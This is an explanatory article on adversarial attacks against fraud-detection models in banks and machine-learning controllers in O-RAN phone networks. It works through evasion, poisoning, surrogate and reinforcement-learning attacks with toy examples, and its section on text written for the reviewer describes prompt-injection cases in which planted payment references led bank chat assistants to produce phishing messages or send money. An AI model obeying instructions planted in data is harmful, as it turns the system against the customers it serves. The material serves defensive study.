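# Adversarial attacks on machine learning in telecommunications and banking

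## What do machine-learning models decide in phone networks and banks?

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is an attempt to make it decide wrongly by tampering with its inputs or training data. Much of the early research concerned images, where a change too small for a person to notice can alter the label a model assigns. In banking, a fraud model scores each payment by how likely it is to be fraudulent, and the score helps determine whether the payment goes through. In mobile networks, models use measurements from base stations to decide which cell should serve a phone or how much radio capacity each group of customers gets. In both cases, some inputs come from people or machines that the bank or operator has no particular reason to trust, which gives attackers an opportunity to tamper with them.

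### One payment through a bank

Suppose someone buys a €640 camera online by card. The shop's payment request reaches the bank that issued the card, and the bank has to answer while the customer waits. The bank's software turns the request into features, the individual inputs to its machine-learning model: the amount, the hour, the type of shop, the country, whether the card has been used at this shop before, and how many times it has been used today.

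The person paying chooses some of these features but not others. In *FraudBench*, a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit-risk models, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) let an attacker influence the fields that describe the transaction or that customers report about themselves, but not freely rewrite credit-bureau records, internal risk scores or the account's history. Some features don't fit neatly into either group. For example, the bank counts the day's payments itself, but a fraudster can keep that count down by waiting until the next day to make another.

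The fraud model then turns the features into a score. Many banks use boosted decision trees for this. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions ("is the amount above €500?", "is the shop new to this card?") that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score a payment, the software adds the numbers from all the trees to a starting value and converts the sum *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). In an invented example where 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, the starting value is about −6.4. If the trees that use the amount add 2.1, those that use the shop add 1.6, and those that use the hour add 1.0, the sum is about −1.7, which converts to a fraud probability of roughly 16%.

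Tree-based models suit this job because payment records are tables that mix different kinds of data. A tree can split on an amount and then on a country code, even though the two are on different scales, and it handles abrupt jumps in risk well. Zeng and colleagues note that neural networks built for tables do not consistently beat tree-based methods on typical tabular data. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025), a newsletter article from the European Central Bank (ECB), reports on workshops with 13 banks, which mainly used tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection. Neural networks were also in use, mainly for fraud detection. None of the 13 banks used generative AI to detect fraud, according to the accompanying slides, the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025).

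The bank compares the score of 16% with a decision threshold, the score above which it blocks a payment or sends it for review. Alongside the model, banks commonly run fixed rules written by people. For example, a bank might refuse every payment from a card reported stolen, whatever the model's score. If the camera purchase breaks none of these rules but scores above the review threshold, it triggers an alert, and a fraud investigator examines it and may phone the customer. The ECB found that every bank in its workshops kept some human involvement, though the amount varied considerably. At some banks a person makes the final decision, while at others people only check after a payment has been stopped or let through, for example when a client complains.

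The last step comes weeks later, when the cardholder reads a statement, does not recognise the camera, and complains. The bank may then reverse the payment through the card network, a procedure called a chargeback, and it records the payment as fraud. It records undisputed payments as legitimate. The next version of the model learns from these labels, but some are wrong, because some victims never notice a small theft and some customers dispute purchases they did make. When the bank blocks a payment outright, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

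None of the banks in the ECB's sample lets a fraud model keep learning on its own once it is in use. Reviewers feed their findings back, and staff test each new version before it goes live. This slows the banks' response to new kinds of fraud, but a corrupted label can't do any harm until a model retrained on it has passed testing.

### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

Because fraud is rare, accuracy is a misleading measure of a fraud model. One of the public datasets in FraudBench holds 284,807 card payments, of which 0.17% are fraudulent. A model that labeled every payment legitimate would be 99.83% accurate but detect no fraud.

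Two other measures show the problem. Recall is the share of all frauds that the model catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that turn out to be fraud. The table compares the model that passes everything with a hypothetical working model at two thresholds.

| Model | Frauds caught | False positives | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 99.83% | 0% | none (no alarms) |
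| Working model, low threshold | 1,360 | 9,983 | 98.97% | 80% | 12% |
| Working model, high threshold | 1,020 | 998 | 99.83% | 60% | 51% |

The model that catches 1,360 frauds has the lowest accuracy of those compared. Its low threshold wrongly flags 1% of the 998,300 legitimate payments, which annoys nearly ten thousand customers, more than seven for every fraud caught. Raising the threshold removes nine in ten of those false positives but misses another 340 frauds. Every bank has to choose a threshold, and an attacker only has to keep a payment's score below it.

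PR-AUC summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall in one number. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. A perfect ranking, with every fraud above every legitimate payment, gives 1, while a random ranking gives about the base rate, here 0.0017. Zeng and colleagues use PR-AUC as their main measure for this reason.

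The PR-AUC of a random ranking depends on how common fraud is in the dataset. It is about 0.035 on FraudBench's online-payments data, where 3.5% of transactions are fraudulent, so comparing PR-AUC there with PR-AUC on the 0.17% card data means little. The measure also counts a €5 fraud the same as a €5,000 one and averages over thresholds that no bank would use. Because fraud is rare, small tests are unreliable too. To save computing time, FraudBench draws a tenth of each dataset and tests on a fifth of that. This leaves about ten frauds in each test set for the card data, so a single missed fraud lowers recall by about ten percentage points.

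### How many banks run these models

The European Banking Authority's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) reports that 92% of EU banks deploy AI and the other 8% are piloting or discussing it. *Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026), a speech by a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, puts the share at more than 85% for the large banks under European supervision. Both figures cover AI of every kind, including coding assistants and document search tools, so they don't show what machine-learning models decide.

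Roughly a third of Europe's largest banks reported using a live AI system to detect fraud, according to an estimate based on the ECB's workshop slides. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for this purpose, and the ECB describes those ten as about 26% of the significant institutions (the large banks that it supervises directly) reporting such use in production. That implies around 38 banks, out of some 110 institutions that supplied data for 2024. Zeng and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that payments are "overwhelmingly" screened by machine learning. Both could be true if the banks with models handle most of the payments, but the ECB's figures don't show whether they do.

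The evidence from outside Europe is weaker. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 58% of the firms it surveyed were at least piloting AI for fraud detection, but this figure does not separate trials from live systems. The ECB's findings on how banks run their models are also limited, because they rely on the banks' own descriptions, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from so few banks.

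### One phone through a mobile network

When a train passenger watches a video on a phone, the phone receives it by radio from a base station. As the train moves, a neighbouring cell may be able to serve the phone better. In a traditional network, equipment from a single supplier decides when to switch the phone to that cell, and the measurements behind the decision stay inside the equipment. O-RAN, a network design with open interfaces between parts from different suppliers, lets separate software use the measurements and make the decision.

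O-RAN splits the base station into three parts. The radio unit, at the antenna, sends and receives the signal. The distributed unit handles moment-to-moment scheduling, assigning resource blocks, the smallest units of radio capacity. The central unit manages each phone's connection. A software platform above them, the RAN Intelligent Controller (RIC), runs control applications.

*From Telemetry to Intelligence* (Mayhoub, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the distributed and central units gather key performance metrics (KPMs), such as throughput and signal quality, and send them over an interface called E2 to the near-real-time RIC. An application there, called an xApp, reads the KPMs, makes a decision and sends a command back over E2. The loop takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The KPMs might show that the passenger's current cell is using 92% of its resource blocks and the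 next cell only 35%. An xApp for traffic steering, which finds the best cell for each phone, would then order a switch to the next cell, even if its signal is a little weaker, to keep the video playing.

Another xApp might divide capacity among network slices, which are shares of the network that an operator reserves for one kind of service. With 100 resource blocks, it could assign 50 to video, 30 to a hospital's equipment and 20 to electricity meters, then change the split a moment later when the hospital gets busy. The operator may have signed a service level agreement that promises the hospital a minimum speed, in which case giving the hospital too few blocks would breach the contract.

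Researchers mostly train such controllers by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (Kirana, Keyela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls it the preferred method. One reason is that nobody can label the right answer in advance. Lu, Yan and colleagues (2026) stress another in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN*, which is that each decision changes later network conditions. For example, a phone moved now adds to the load on its new cell for minutes. The controller observes the KPMs, tries a split, and receives a reward, perhaps total throughput minus a penalty for each broken service promise. Over many rounds it learns which splits earn high rewards.

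Fraud models and network controllers get feedback from different sources, which matters for security. A fraud model's mistakes come to light when customers complain, so the feedback comes from outside the model. A network controller's reward, however, is often calculated from the same key performance measurements (KPMs) it used to make its decision. If those measurements are false, both the decision and the reward are wrong.

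A second, slower controller, the non-real-time RIC, runs applications called rApps. Their control loops take longer than a second, typically minutes to hours. They monitor the whole network, set policies for the xApps through the A1 interface, and handle tasks such as saving energy at night. Both controllers can host software from outside companies. Operators check each application's identity and limit which data it may read, but *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) reports that most RICs do not monitor how an application behaves while it runs.

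### How far operators have got

Nearly all the public evidence of live use concerns rApps. AT&T began using another company's rApp on its production network in July 2025, according to RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025). Converge Digest reported that over half of AT&T's traffic ran on open-capable hardware, while the operator was still rolling out the RIC platform. That hardware could host such software, but the traffic figure does not show that the software is making decisions.

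*How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026) quotes an unnamed engineering lead at a large North American operator, who says rApps there adjust settings around the clock. When a site fails, according to the engineering lead, the system tilts the antennas of neighbouring cells to fill the gap without human approval. Ericsson, which sells rApps, paid for the study, but 58% of the 50 large operators surveyed placed themselves at level 2, "partial autonomy", on a scale that runs to 5, and only 14% at level 3.

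Other operators have announced plans:

- TELUS, in Canada, expected to deploy about 20 rApps in 2026 and 20 more in 2027, according to The Mobile Network's *Telus heads towards a RIC future with Samsung* (2025). A TELUS executive confirmed in TelecomTV's *TELUS puts Samsung's RAN intelligent controller to work* that the platform is the slower, non-real-time kind. Samsung lists load balancing, energy saving and the detection of anomalies among its applications.
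- Verizon has agreed a national roll-out of Ericsson's controller with rApps, and Telecompaper's *Verizon commences roll-out of AI RAN optimisations through Ericsson Intelligent Controller* gives the end of 2026 as the deadline for the first deployments to begin.
- Orange is at the trial stage. As Blackman (2026), in *Orange takes Nokia AI-RAN into live network testing*, reported in September, it was preparing to test Nokia's platform in its live network.

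The evidence on xApps, the faster applications, is mostly about what operators expect to do. In *Open Network Index*, a survey of 50 large operators made with the computer maker Dell, Attwood, Yigit and Gabriel (2026) found that 72% expect to put AI in the near-real-time RIC. Most had not yet scaled AI in their networks. About 34% had deployed Open RAN in some form, and 8% had done so with several suppliers, as O-RAN's designers intended. Operators' forecasts may also be too optimistic. In the 2024 edition, 41% said they would have more than three suppliers in their 5G core networks by 2027, but by 2026 none of those surveyed did. The O-RAN Alliance, the industry body that writes the specifications, concedes in *Multiple operators are getting their hands dirty deploying O-RAN based networks* that deployment is taking longer than many expected.

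SNS Telecom & Research, a market-research firm, projects in RCR Wireless News' *SMO/RIC-based RAN automation gains momentum (Reader Forum)* (2026) that spending on these controllers and their applications will grow by 40% a year through 2030, as operators replace older self-organising tools. But for now, much of the published attack research targets xApps in university testbeds. Those experiments show that an attack can work on the software, but they aren't evidence that an operator runs it for paying customers.

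### Kinds of attack

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, without changing the model, so that it makes a wrong decision. A fraudster can evade a bank's fraud model by replacing one €640 purchase with several smaller ones that each score below the bank's threshold. In a phone network, the attacker alters KPMs before an xApp reads them. Gajjar and colleagues did this to an xApp that looks for radio interference, causing it to misjudge the state of the channel.

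A poisoning attack tampers with the data or feedback from which a model learns, and the harm appears in the model's next version. Criminals who control both the paying and the receiving account could make many payments that follow an unusual pattern and never dispute them, so that the bank records the pattern as legitimate. In a network, a compromised base station could report false KPMs while the operator is collecting training data. A backdoor is a narrower kind of poisoning, in which the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

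In model copying, also called extraction or cloning, the attacker collects a model's inputs and outputs and trains an imitation on them. The attacker can then practise attacks in private on this imitation, called a surrogate model. To copy a bank's model, an attacker might make many small payments and note which ones the bank declines. Copying can be easier inside a RIC, where a malicious application with permission to read shared data may see both the KPMs that go into a neighbouring xApp and the decisions that come out. Gajjar and colleagues built their surrogate from these two kinds of data.

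How an attack works depends heavily on how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals. The attacker might be a dishonest employee who copies a bank's fraud model, or someone at the company that supplied an xApp. If the model is a neural network, the attacker can calculate directly which small change to each feature lowers the score fastest. Boosted trees do not allow that calculation because their scores change in steps rather than smoothly, so Zeng and colleagues evaluated their tree models mainly with black-box attacks.

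In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see inside the model and learns only from its outputs. How much output the attacker sees varies widely. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network*, a study with Deutsche Telekom, Habler, Bitton and colleagues (2022) distinguish access to a model from knowledge about it, and one of their access levels lets the attacker query the model and read its scores. A fraudster at a web shop's checkout normally sees only "approved" or "declined", and each attempt risks losing the card. An application inside a RAN intelligent controller (RIC) may be able to watch thousands of a neighbouring application's decisions without sending any queries.

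## How can a fraudulent payment be shaped to pass a bank's fraud model?

A fraudster with someone else's card or banking login sets a payment's amount, time and recipient, but not the running totals that the bank keeps. A small invented fraud model shows what this split does to an attack. It computes

z = −4 + 2 × (24-hour total, in thousands of euros) + 1.5 if the payee is new + 1 if it is night

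and the bank blocks the payment when z is above 0. The 24-hour total includes the payment that the model is scoring.

If an account has made no other payment that day, a €2,000 transfer at night to a new payee scores −4 + 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 2.5, and the bank blocks it. If the thief instead sends €1,200 to a new payee in the daytime, the transfer scores −4 + 2.4 + 1.5 = −0.1 and goes through. The bank blocks a second €1,200 transfer to another new payee that afternoon, but only because it brings the day's total to €2,400 and the score to 2.3.

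Waiting a day brings the total back down, but the victim's own spending is harder to account for. If the customer bought a €300 train ticket that morning, even the first €1,200 takes the total to €1,500, scores 0.5 and fails. A thief could see the ticket purchase with the customer's login, but not with only the card number.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts features by the fraudster's access to them. Fraudsters control some features, such as the amount. They know others, such as the card number, but can't change them, and they usually don't know the payment history behind the rest. In the toy model, the thief controls the amount and the hour, knows that the payee will be new (the money has to reach an account the thief can empty), and doesn't know about the ticket.

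A bank computes features from each payment before scoring it. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020), a transfer arrives with a few fields, including the amount, the time, the recipient's account and the sender's internet address. The bank's software turns these into a few dozen features, such as the number of payments in the past hour and the average sum sent to that recipient. This makes it hard to reuse attacks designed for image classifiers, where the attacker sees the whole picture and can change any pixel. Such an attack would adjust the computed features directly, and there may be no real payment that produces the result.

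Attacks on image classifiers are also easier to practise, because an attacker can test thousands of pictures without risking a card. Payments are easier to attack in one respect, because they don't have to look innocent. A doctored picture has to fool anyone who sees it, but a bank's investigators look at only a few suspicious payments. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a strange payment usually succeeds once it gets past the automatic checks.

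### Following the gradient

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method. It computes

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where x is the list of features and J measures how far the model's answer is from the truth. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which way to push each feature to make that error larger, and ε sets the size of the push. Because the formula keeps only the sign of the gradient, every feature moves by the same amount.

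In the toy model all three weights are positive, so the attack lowers every feature by ε and z falls by 4.5ε. For the blocked €2,000 night payment, ε = 0.56 is enough to pass the model. The amount drops to €1,440, and "new payee" and "night" each drop from 1 to 0.44, which gives a score of −0.02. But nobody can send this payment, because "new payee" can only be 0 or 1.

Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, ran this attack on a logistic regression, which, like the toy model, converts a weighted sum to a probability. They used the public card-payment data that FraudBench also includes. With ε at 2.2, recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. In round numbers, the model caught 90 of the 98 frauds in the test set before the attack, and the attack got 36 of those 90 past it.

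They then tested the 36 altered frauds on a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees and has no gradient for an attacker to follow. It classified 34 of them, or 94%, as legitimate. That percentage excludes the frauds that the attack had failed to hide from the logistic regression. Of the 90 frauds that the logistic regression had caught before they were altered, about 38% got past both models.

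Fok and colleagues suggest that the attack transferred because both models learned from the same data and so drew similar boundaries. An attacker outside the bank would rarely have that advantage. Carminati and colleagues found that attacks transferred much less often when they assumed an attacker inside the bank who could insert computed features directly. Two gradient methods succeeded 98% and 99% of the time, but only 16% of the attacks transferred. A third method succeeded 12% of the time, and 9% of its attacks transferred.

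In *Foe for Fraud*, recall oddly stopped falling at 0.56, however large ε became. A logistic regression's score is a weighted sum, so bigger steps in the right direction should keep lowering it until the model catches no fraud. Rounding is one possible explanation. When the model is practically certain that a payment is fraudulent, the computed gradient can round to zero, and the attack then leaves the payment unchanged. If so, the plateau reflects a weakness in the attack rather than robustness in the model.

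The bigger problem is that nearly all of the attack consists of changes to numbers that no customer can set. To protect confidentiality, the dataset's publishers replaced every feature except time and amount with 28 numbers, V1 to V28, each a mixture of the originals. In the example that Fok and colleagues print, the attack moves every feature by 2.2, including the amount, which falls from 19.73 to 17.53, and the time, which shifts by about two seconds. A change of 2.2 is trivial for the time but large for V19, which went from −0.002 to −2.2. The public data offers no way to check whether any real payment would produce the altered values.

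### Making the altered record possible

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021) had already worked on part of this problem in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*. They applied three black-box attacks designed for images to a boosted-tree model of loan risk. At first, none of the attacks worked.

The three attacks failed at first because they used the wrong decision threshold. Attack software written for images counts an attack as successful once the score for the unwanted label drops below 0.5. Where fraud is rare, models give low scores to nearly everything, so institutions set the threshold much lower, in this case at 0.192. A loan application with a risk score of 0.275 would fail the check, but the software stopped there because the score was already below 0.5. When Cartella and colleagues built the true threshold into the attacks, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% for all three.

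The experiment used loan applications rather than payments. The German Credit dataset contains 1,000 of them, and the experiment treated the 300 rejected ones as frauds. The model correctly flagged 82 of these in the test set, and each attack got all 82 accepted by altering them. Many of the altered applications were invalid, though. In one attack, 87% of the values it produced were impossible, such as a fraction in a yes-or-no field. The team then added corrections that rounded such values to valid ones, and the success rate stayed at 100%.

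They then locked four fields that they assumed an applicant couldn't change: age, credit history, guarantors, and personal status and sex. The success rate didn't drop. How serious this is depends on which fields stayed open. In one successful case, the attack changed only the status of the applicant's current account, and the risk score fell from 0.275 to 0.127. A lender that holds the account can check that field in its own records. If that field had also been locked, this attack would have failed.

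Cartella and colleagues also tried to avoid changing fields that a human inspector would look at. For one attack, this cut the number of changes to such fields from 592 to 214. Lunghi and colleagues consider this effort wasted for card fraud, since people check so few of the payments. Its value probably depends on the business, since a loan officer, for example, may read every application.

The paper's strongest evidence comes from a test on a fraud-detection system in live use. Cartella and colleagues prepared 44 altered fraudulent transactions on a surrogate model and submitted them to the system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six without human review. That is a success rate of 13.6%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 5% and 27%. The team cited confidentiality and disclosed nothing about the kind of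 transaction involved, so it is hard to know which other systems the result applies to. Even so, the success rate in the laboratory was 100%, which suggests that laboratory figures can overstate how well these attacks work in production.

### Practising on a copy of the bank's model

Testing an attack on a surrogate model is an older idea than most of the research on fraud. Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013) that attackers could evade common classifiers with high probability even if they had only a copy of the classifier learned from a small substitute dataset.

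Researchers in Milan first tested mimicry, which means making frauds resemble the customer's normal payments, against BankSealer, a system that profiles each customer's spending and ranks new payments by risk. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system*, Carminati, Polino and colleagues (2018) built a tool for mimicry and confirmed, using data from one of Italy's largest banks, that it could work.

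Their 2020 study added the surrogate and avoided impossible features by starting with payments that someone could actually send. The attack proposes an ordinary payment, calculates the features that a bank would derive from it, and runs them through the surrogate. If the surrogate flags the payment, the attacker drops it. In the toy model, the attacker would try €1,200 at various hours and add up the 24-hour total each time, rather than lowering the total directly and hoping that some payment matches it.

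The attacker sets only the payment's amount and time, but needs a lot of information to choose them. The attacker needs a set of bank transactions, perhaps an old leaked one, to train the surrogate, and about a month of the victim's payment history to work out the totals. Malware on the victim's device could collect that history. Carminati and colleagues had two sets of real transfers from one bank, covering 2012–13 and 2014–15. They trained the surrogate on the older set and the bank's detectors on the newer one. Since the data contained no known frauds, bank staff helped them write artificial ones.

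The table shows results for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector. The ranges cover three plans, from 20 payments of €2,500 per victim to five of €15,000. An attack counts as caught if the bank flags any payment against that victim.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack payments missed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
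| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Random forest with analyst feedback | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

BankSealer's poor results are weak evidence that deployed systems aren't ready for clever attackers, although Carminati and colleagues present them that way. BankSealer also missed 89% of the ordinary artificial frauds, which involved no evasion. The team had kept the bank's own settings, which mainly treated payments from abroad as suspicious, while the simulated attacker used a domestic internet address. The results therefore reflect poor tuning more than the strength of the attack. The random forest provides better evidence because it missed only 4% of ordinary frauds but around 60% of the attack payments.

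In the random forest's row, each attack payment had a better than even chance of passing, yet the bank caught at least 68% of the attacks, because a thief who sends several payments needs every one to pass. The plan with only five payments per victim did best against this detector.

Against the neural network, the attack succeeded about as often whether or not the attacker knew which features the bank computed. When the attacker had full knowledge, no detector caught any of the fraudulent payments. The experiment's design guaranteed this, because the attacker held an exact copy of the bank's model and sent only payments that the copy had accepted.

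Carminati and colleagues acknowledge obstacles for the attacker, including banks' tight control of their data and a real risk of prosecution. Both datasets came from one bank, so the experiments don't show how well a surrogate trained on another bank's customers would work. They also note that undetected frauds could end up in the training data as legitimate payments, which would turn evasion into poisoning.

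Some newer work on models for tabular data is less careful about what an attacker can change. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes an attack that trains a small neural network to imitate the target, then follows that network's gradient for 50 steps. The attack can change every feature within the range seen in the data, and it doesn't check whether the new values are consistent with each other. It also assumes that the attacker can see the target's output probabilities, which a shop's checkout doesn't display.

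### Learning from approvals and refusals

Now suppose that the thief has no bank data and no view of the victim's history, only a supply of stolen cards. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023), a review of the field, credits El-Awady with showing that reinforcement learning suits this situation. FRAUD-RLA, the attack that Lunghi and colleagues designed, develops the approach. It has these parts:

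- **State:** the complete payment, including features that the attacker can't see. The attacking program, called the agent, observes only the known ones.
- **Action:** a value for each feature that the attacker controls.
- **Reward:** 1 if the bank accepts the payment and 0 if it blocks it.

The agent treats each payment as a complete round with one choice and one reward. A small neural network takes the known features and produces a bell-shaped probability distribution over the controllable ones. It also learns how the controllable features vary together, since high amounts, for example, are more normal in a luxury shop. The agent draws a payment from this distribution and submits it. Proximal policy optimization, a standard training method, then shifts the distribution towards payments that got through.

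Against the toy model, the agent would start by trying amounts across the whole range. A daytime payment of €1,800 scores 1.1 and gets no reward, while one of €900 scores −0.7 and gets a reward of 1. On cards that have already spent €300 that day, a €1,200 payment scores 0.5 and fails, but a €900 payment scores −0.1 and still passes. Over many rounds, the distribution of amounts would shift towards €900 and below, although the agent never learns what any cardholder has spent.

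The attack might drift toward very small payments, because a €5 fraud earns the same reward as a €900 one. Lunghi and colleagues limit this by pairing each fraud model with a rule that rejects any payment with a feature among the most extreme 10% of training values. Their success rates still measure the share of fraudulent payments that pass rather than the amount stolen, which is what a thief cares about.

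They tested the attack on simulated customers and card terminals, on the public card data that Fok and colleagues used, and on artificial clusters of points. They compared it with a simple mimicry attack, which had the advantage of a sample of genuine payments to copy. The table shows average success over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts in some of the settings.

| Setting | Fraud model | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 | Best mimicry |
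|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, attacker controls everything | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulation, attacker controls everything | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulation, card and terminal history hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulation, card and terminal history hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Card data, 25% of features fixed and 50% hidden | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
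| Card data, 25% of features fixed and 50% hidden | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The settings in which the attacker cannot see the card's history most resemble the situation of a thief with a stolen card, and in them the results depended greatly on the model. The neural network let through almost all the fraudulent payments. The random forest let through 28% after 4,000 attempts, compared with the 18% of ordinary frauds it had missed before any attack, so the agent learned very little. Results on the artificial clusters were similar. When the groups were well separated and most features were fixed or hidden, the attack passed the random forest at most 7% of the time.

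This is fairly good news for banks, which mostly use tree-based models, but it isn't conclusive. Lunghi and colleagues did not test boosted trees, which let through more attack payments than the random forest did in the Milan study. The 64% on real card data is harder to interpret because V1 to V28 have no readable meaning, so the team chose at random which of them the attacker could control.

The attack also uses up cards quickly. In the experiment's design, a refusal can block the card as well as the payment, and a 28% success rate over 4,000 attempts means about 2,880 refusals. Lunghi and colleagues also balanced their datasets between fraudulent and genuine payments, although real fraud is rare. They say FRAUD-RLA is no immediate threat to a working system. It doesn't handle features that are categories, such as the type of shop, or limits on how often a card can be used. The reward also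 arrives at once, whereas a bank with human reviewers might take hours to decide. As a defence, the researchers were studying models that learn mainly from features the attacker can't control or see.

### Text written for the reviewer

A payment also carries text chosen by the sender, such as the payment reference. If a bank used a language model to review its fraud alerts, the model might read that text. Suppose the second €1,200 payment, which the toy model blocks, goes to such a reviewer with the reference "second instalment, kitchen fitting". Even if false, this text gives an innocent reason for two large payments in a day. A fraudster could instead write an instruction to the reviewer, which is known as prompt injection.

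No published study appears to have measured how often such text misleads a language model that reviews bank fraud alerts. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) surveyed 18 sources on language models in fraud work and found that most had no adversarial testing. It also found little on the scoring of bank payments.

One reason may be that few banks use language models this way, as the ECB's workshops suggested. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) also reports that language models on their own can't compete with conventional models at picking out suspicious money-laundering alerts. Some systems give them a supporting role. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system in live use that looks for money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen funds, and uses a language model to explain the alert to a human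 analyst. Planted text could still slant the explanation, but the analyst would make the decision.

The closest measurement comes from a computer security paper, *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), in which language models reviewed alerts about possible intrusions. The models closed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed a real attack. As a result, 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected no longer appeared in the analysts' queue. Letting the model close alerts only at very high confidence recovered six of 17 lost attacks. These errors occurred on the ordinary stream of alerts. The researchers also tested an attacker who rewrites the fields they control, such as a program's command line, and tries again after each verdict. A fraudster who can edit a payment reference is in much the same position.

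Text in payment records has already misled the chat assistants that answer bank customers' questions. Blue41, a company that sells monitoring for AI agents, sent a €0.02 transfer to an account at a European bank with instructions hidden in the description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it produced a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to log in again. The bank had filters against such text, but the description looked harmless on its own.

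Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports a similar flaw at another bank, where text in payment references could lead the assistant to run an attacker's code in the customer's banking session. In the demonstration, the testers also repeated some of the references' instructions in their own question to the assistant, so the attack didn't rely on the references alone. Both banks fixed the problem. The second bank also advertises AI agents that continuously analyse transactions. Positive Security notes that attackers might target those too, but it didn't test this.

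An attack can do more harm when its target is an assistant that can move money. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives an example from a simulated bank. A user asks a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, about a past transaction. The bank tool's reply contains a planted instruction, and the model sends $10.99 to a stranger's account. This is a single example, and the model is far weaker than today's best.

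A false claim, like the kitchen-fitting text, may be harder for a fraud reviewer to stop than an outright instruction, because it contains no instruction to detect. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) points out that current defences look for instructions hidden in data. One of them, which marks untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from its instructions, cut the success rate of injections from over 50% to below 2%. But false claims don't always work. In one experiment that the paper cites, Thornton planted comments in computer code saying that someone had already audited it, and the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models did not change significantly.

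## Do the laboratory attacks on fraud models hold under realistic limits?

Many published attacks on fraud models succeed with records that no customer could submit. One cause is the way software converts categories into numbers for the model. It gives each card brand its own column, with a 1 for the brand used and a 0 for the others. With columns for Visa and Mastercard, a Visa payment is stored as (1, 0). An attack designed for images adjusts these values as if they were pixels, producing a record such as (0.9, 0.1), which is impossible because a card can't be partly Visa and partly Mastercard.

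An attack can also make a loan record inconsistent, because the amount, rate and term determine the instalment. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the instalment to $300 without changing the other three fields, the lender's software can detect the mismatch and reject the record before the model scores it.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on models that use tabular data. It checked whether they accounted for three kinds of limit: fields the attacker can't change, the values each field allows, and the relations between fields. Although 44 of the studies took some account of whether the altered records were possible, only 13 covered all three limits. Studies most often neglected the relations between fields. All 53 measured how well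 the attack fooled the model, but only one measured success by the money the bank lost.

Most attacks keep the altered record within a set distance of the original, and this limit also distorts the results. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) points out that switching a category is always a large jump, while a number can change a little at a time. In the card example, switching brands from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is a distance of about 1.41. A small distance limit therefore rules out changing the card brand, even if a thief has cards of both brands.

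### One attack under four sets of rules

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much such limits matter. It attacks the same model and the same test records under four protocols:

- Unconstrained: the attack can change any feature, and invalid records count.
- Filtered: the attack runs as before, and a checker then throws out the invalid records.
- Projection: the software repairs the record after each step of the attack, so the next step starts from the repaired version.
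- Projection with masking: the software also freezes every feature that the attacker doesn't control.

The benchmark uses four public datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Frauds or defaults | Rules that a valid record must meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | 284,807 | 0.17% | None, because the features are anonymous |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 590,540 | 3.5% | Valid categories; no negative amounts or counts |
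| Lending Club loans | 1,340,968 | 20.0% | Correct instalment; no more open accounts than total accounts; valid loan term |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | Valid categories; plausible amounts and locations |

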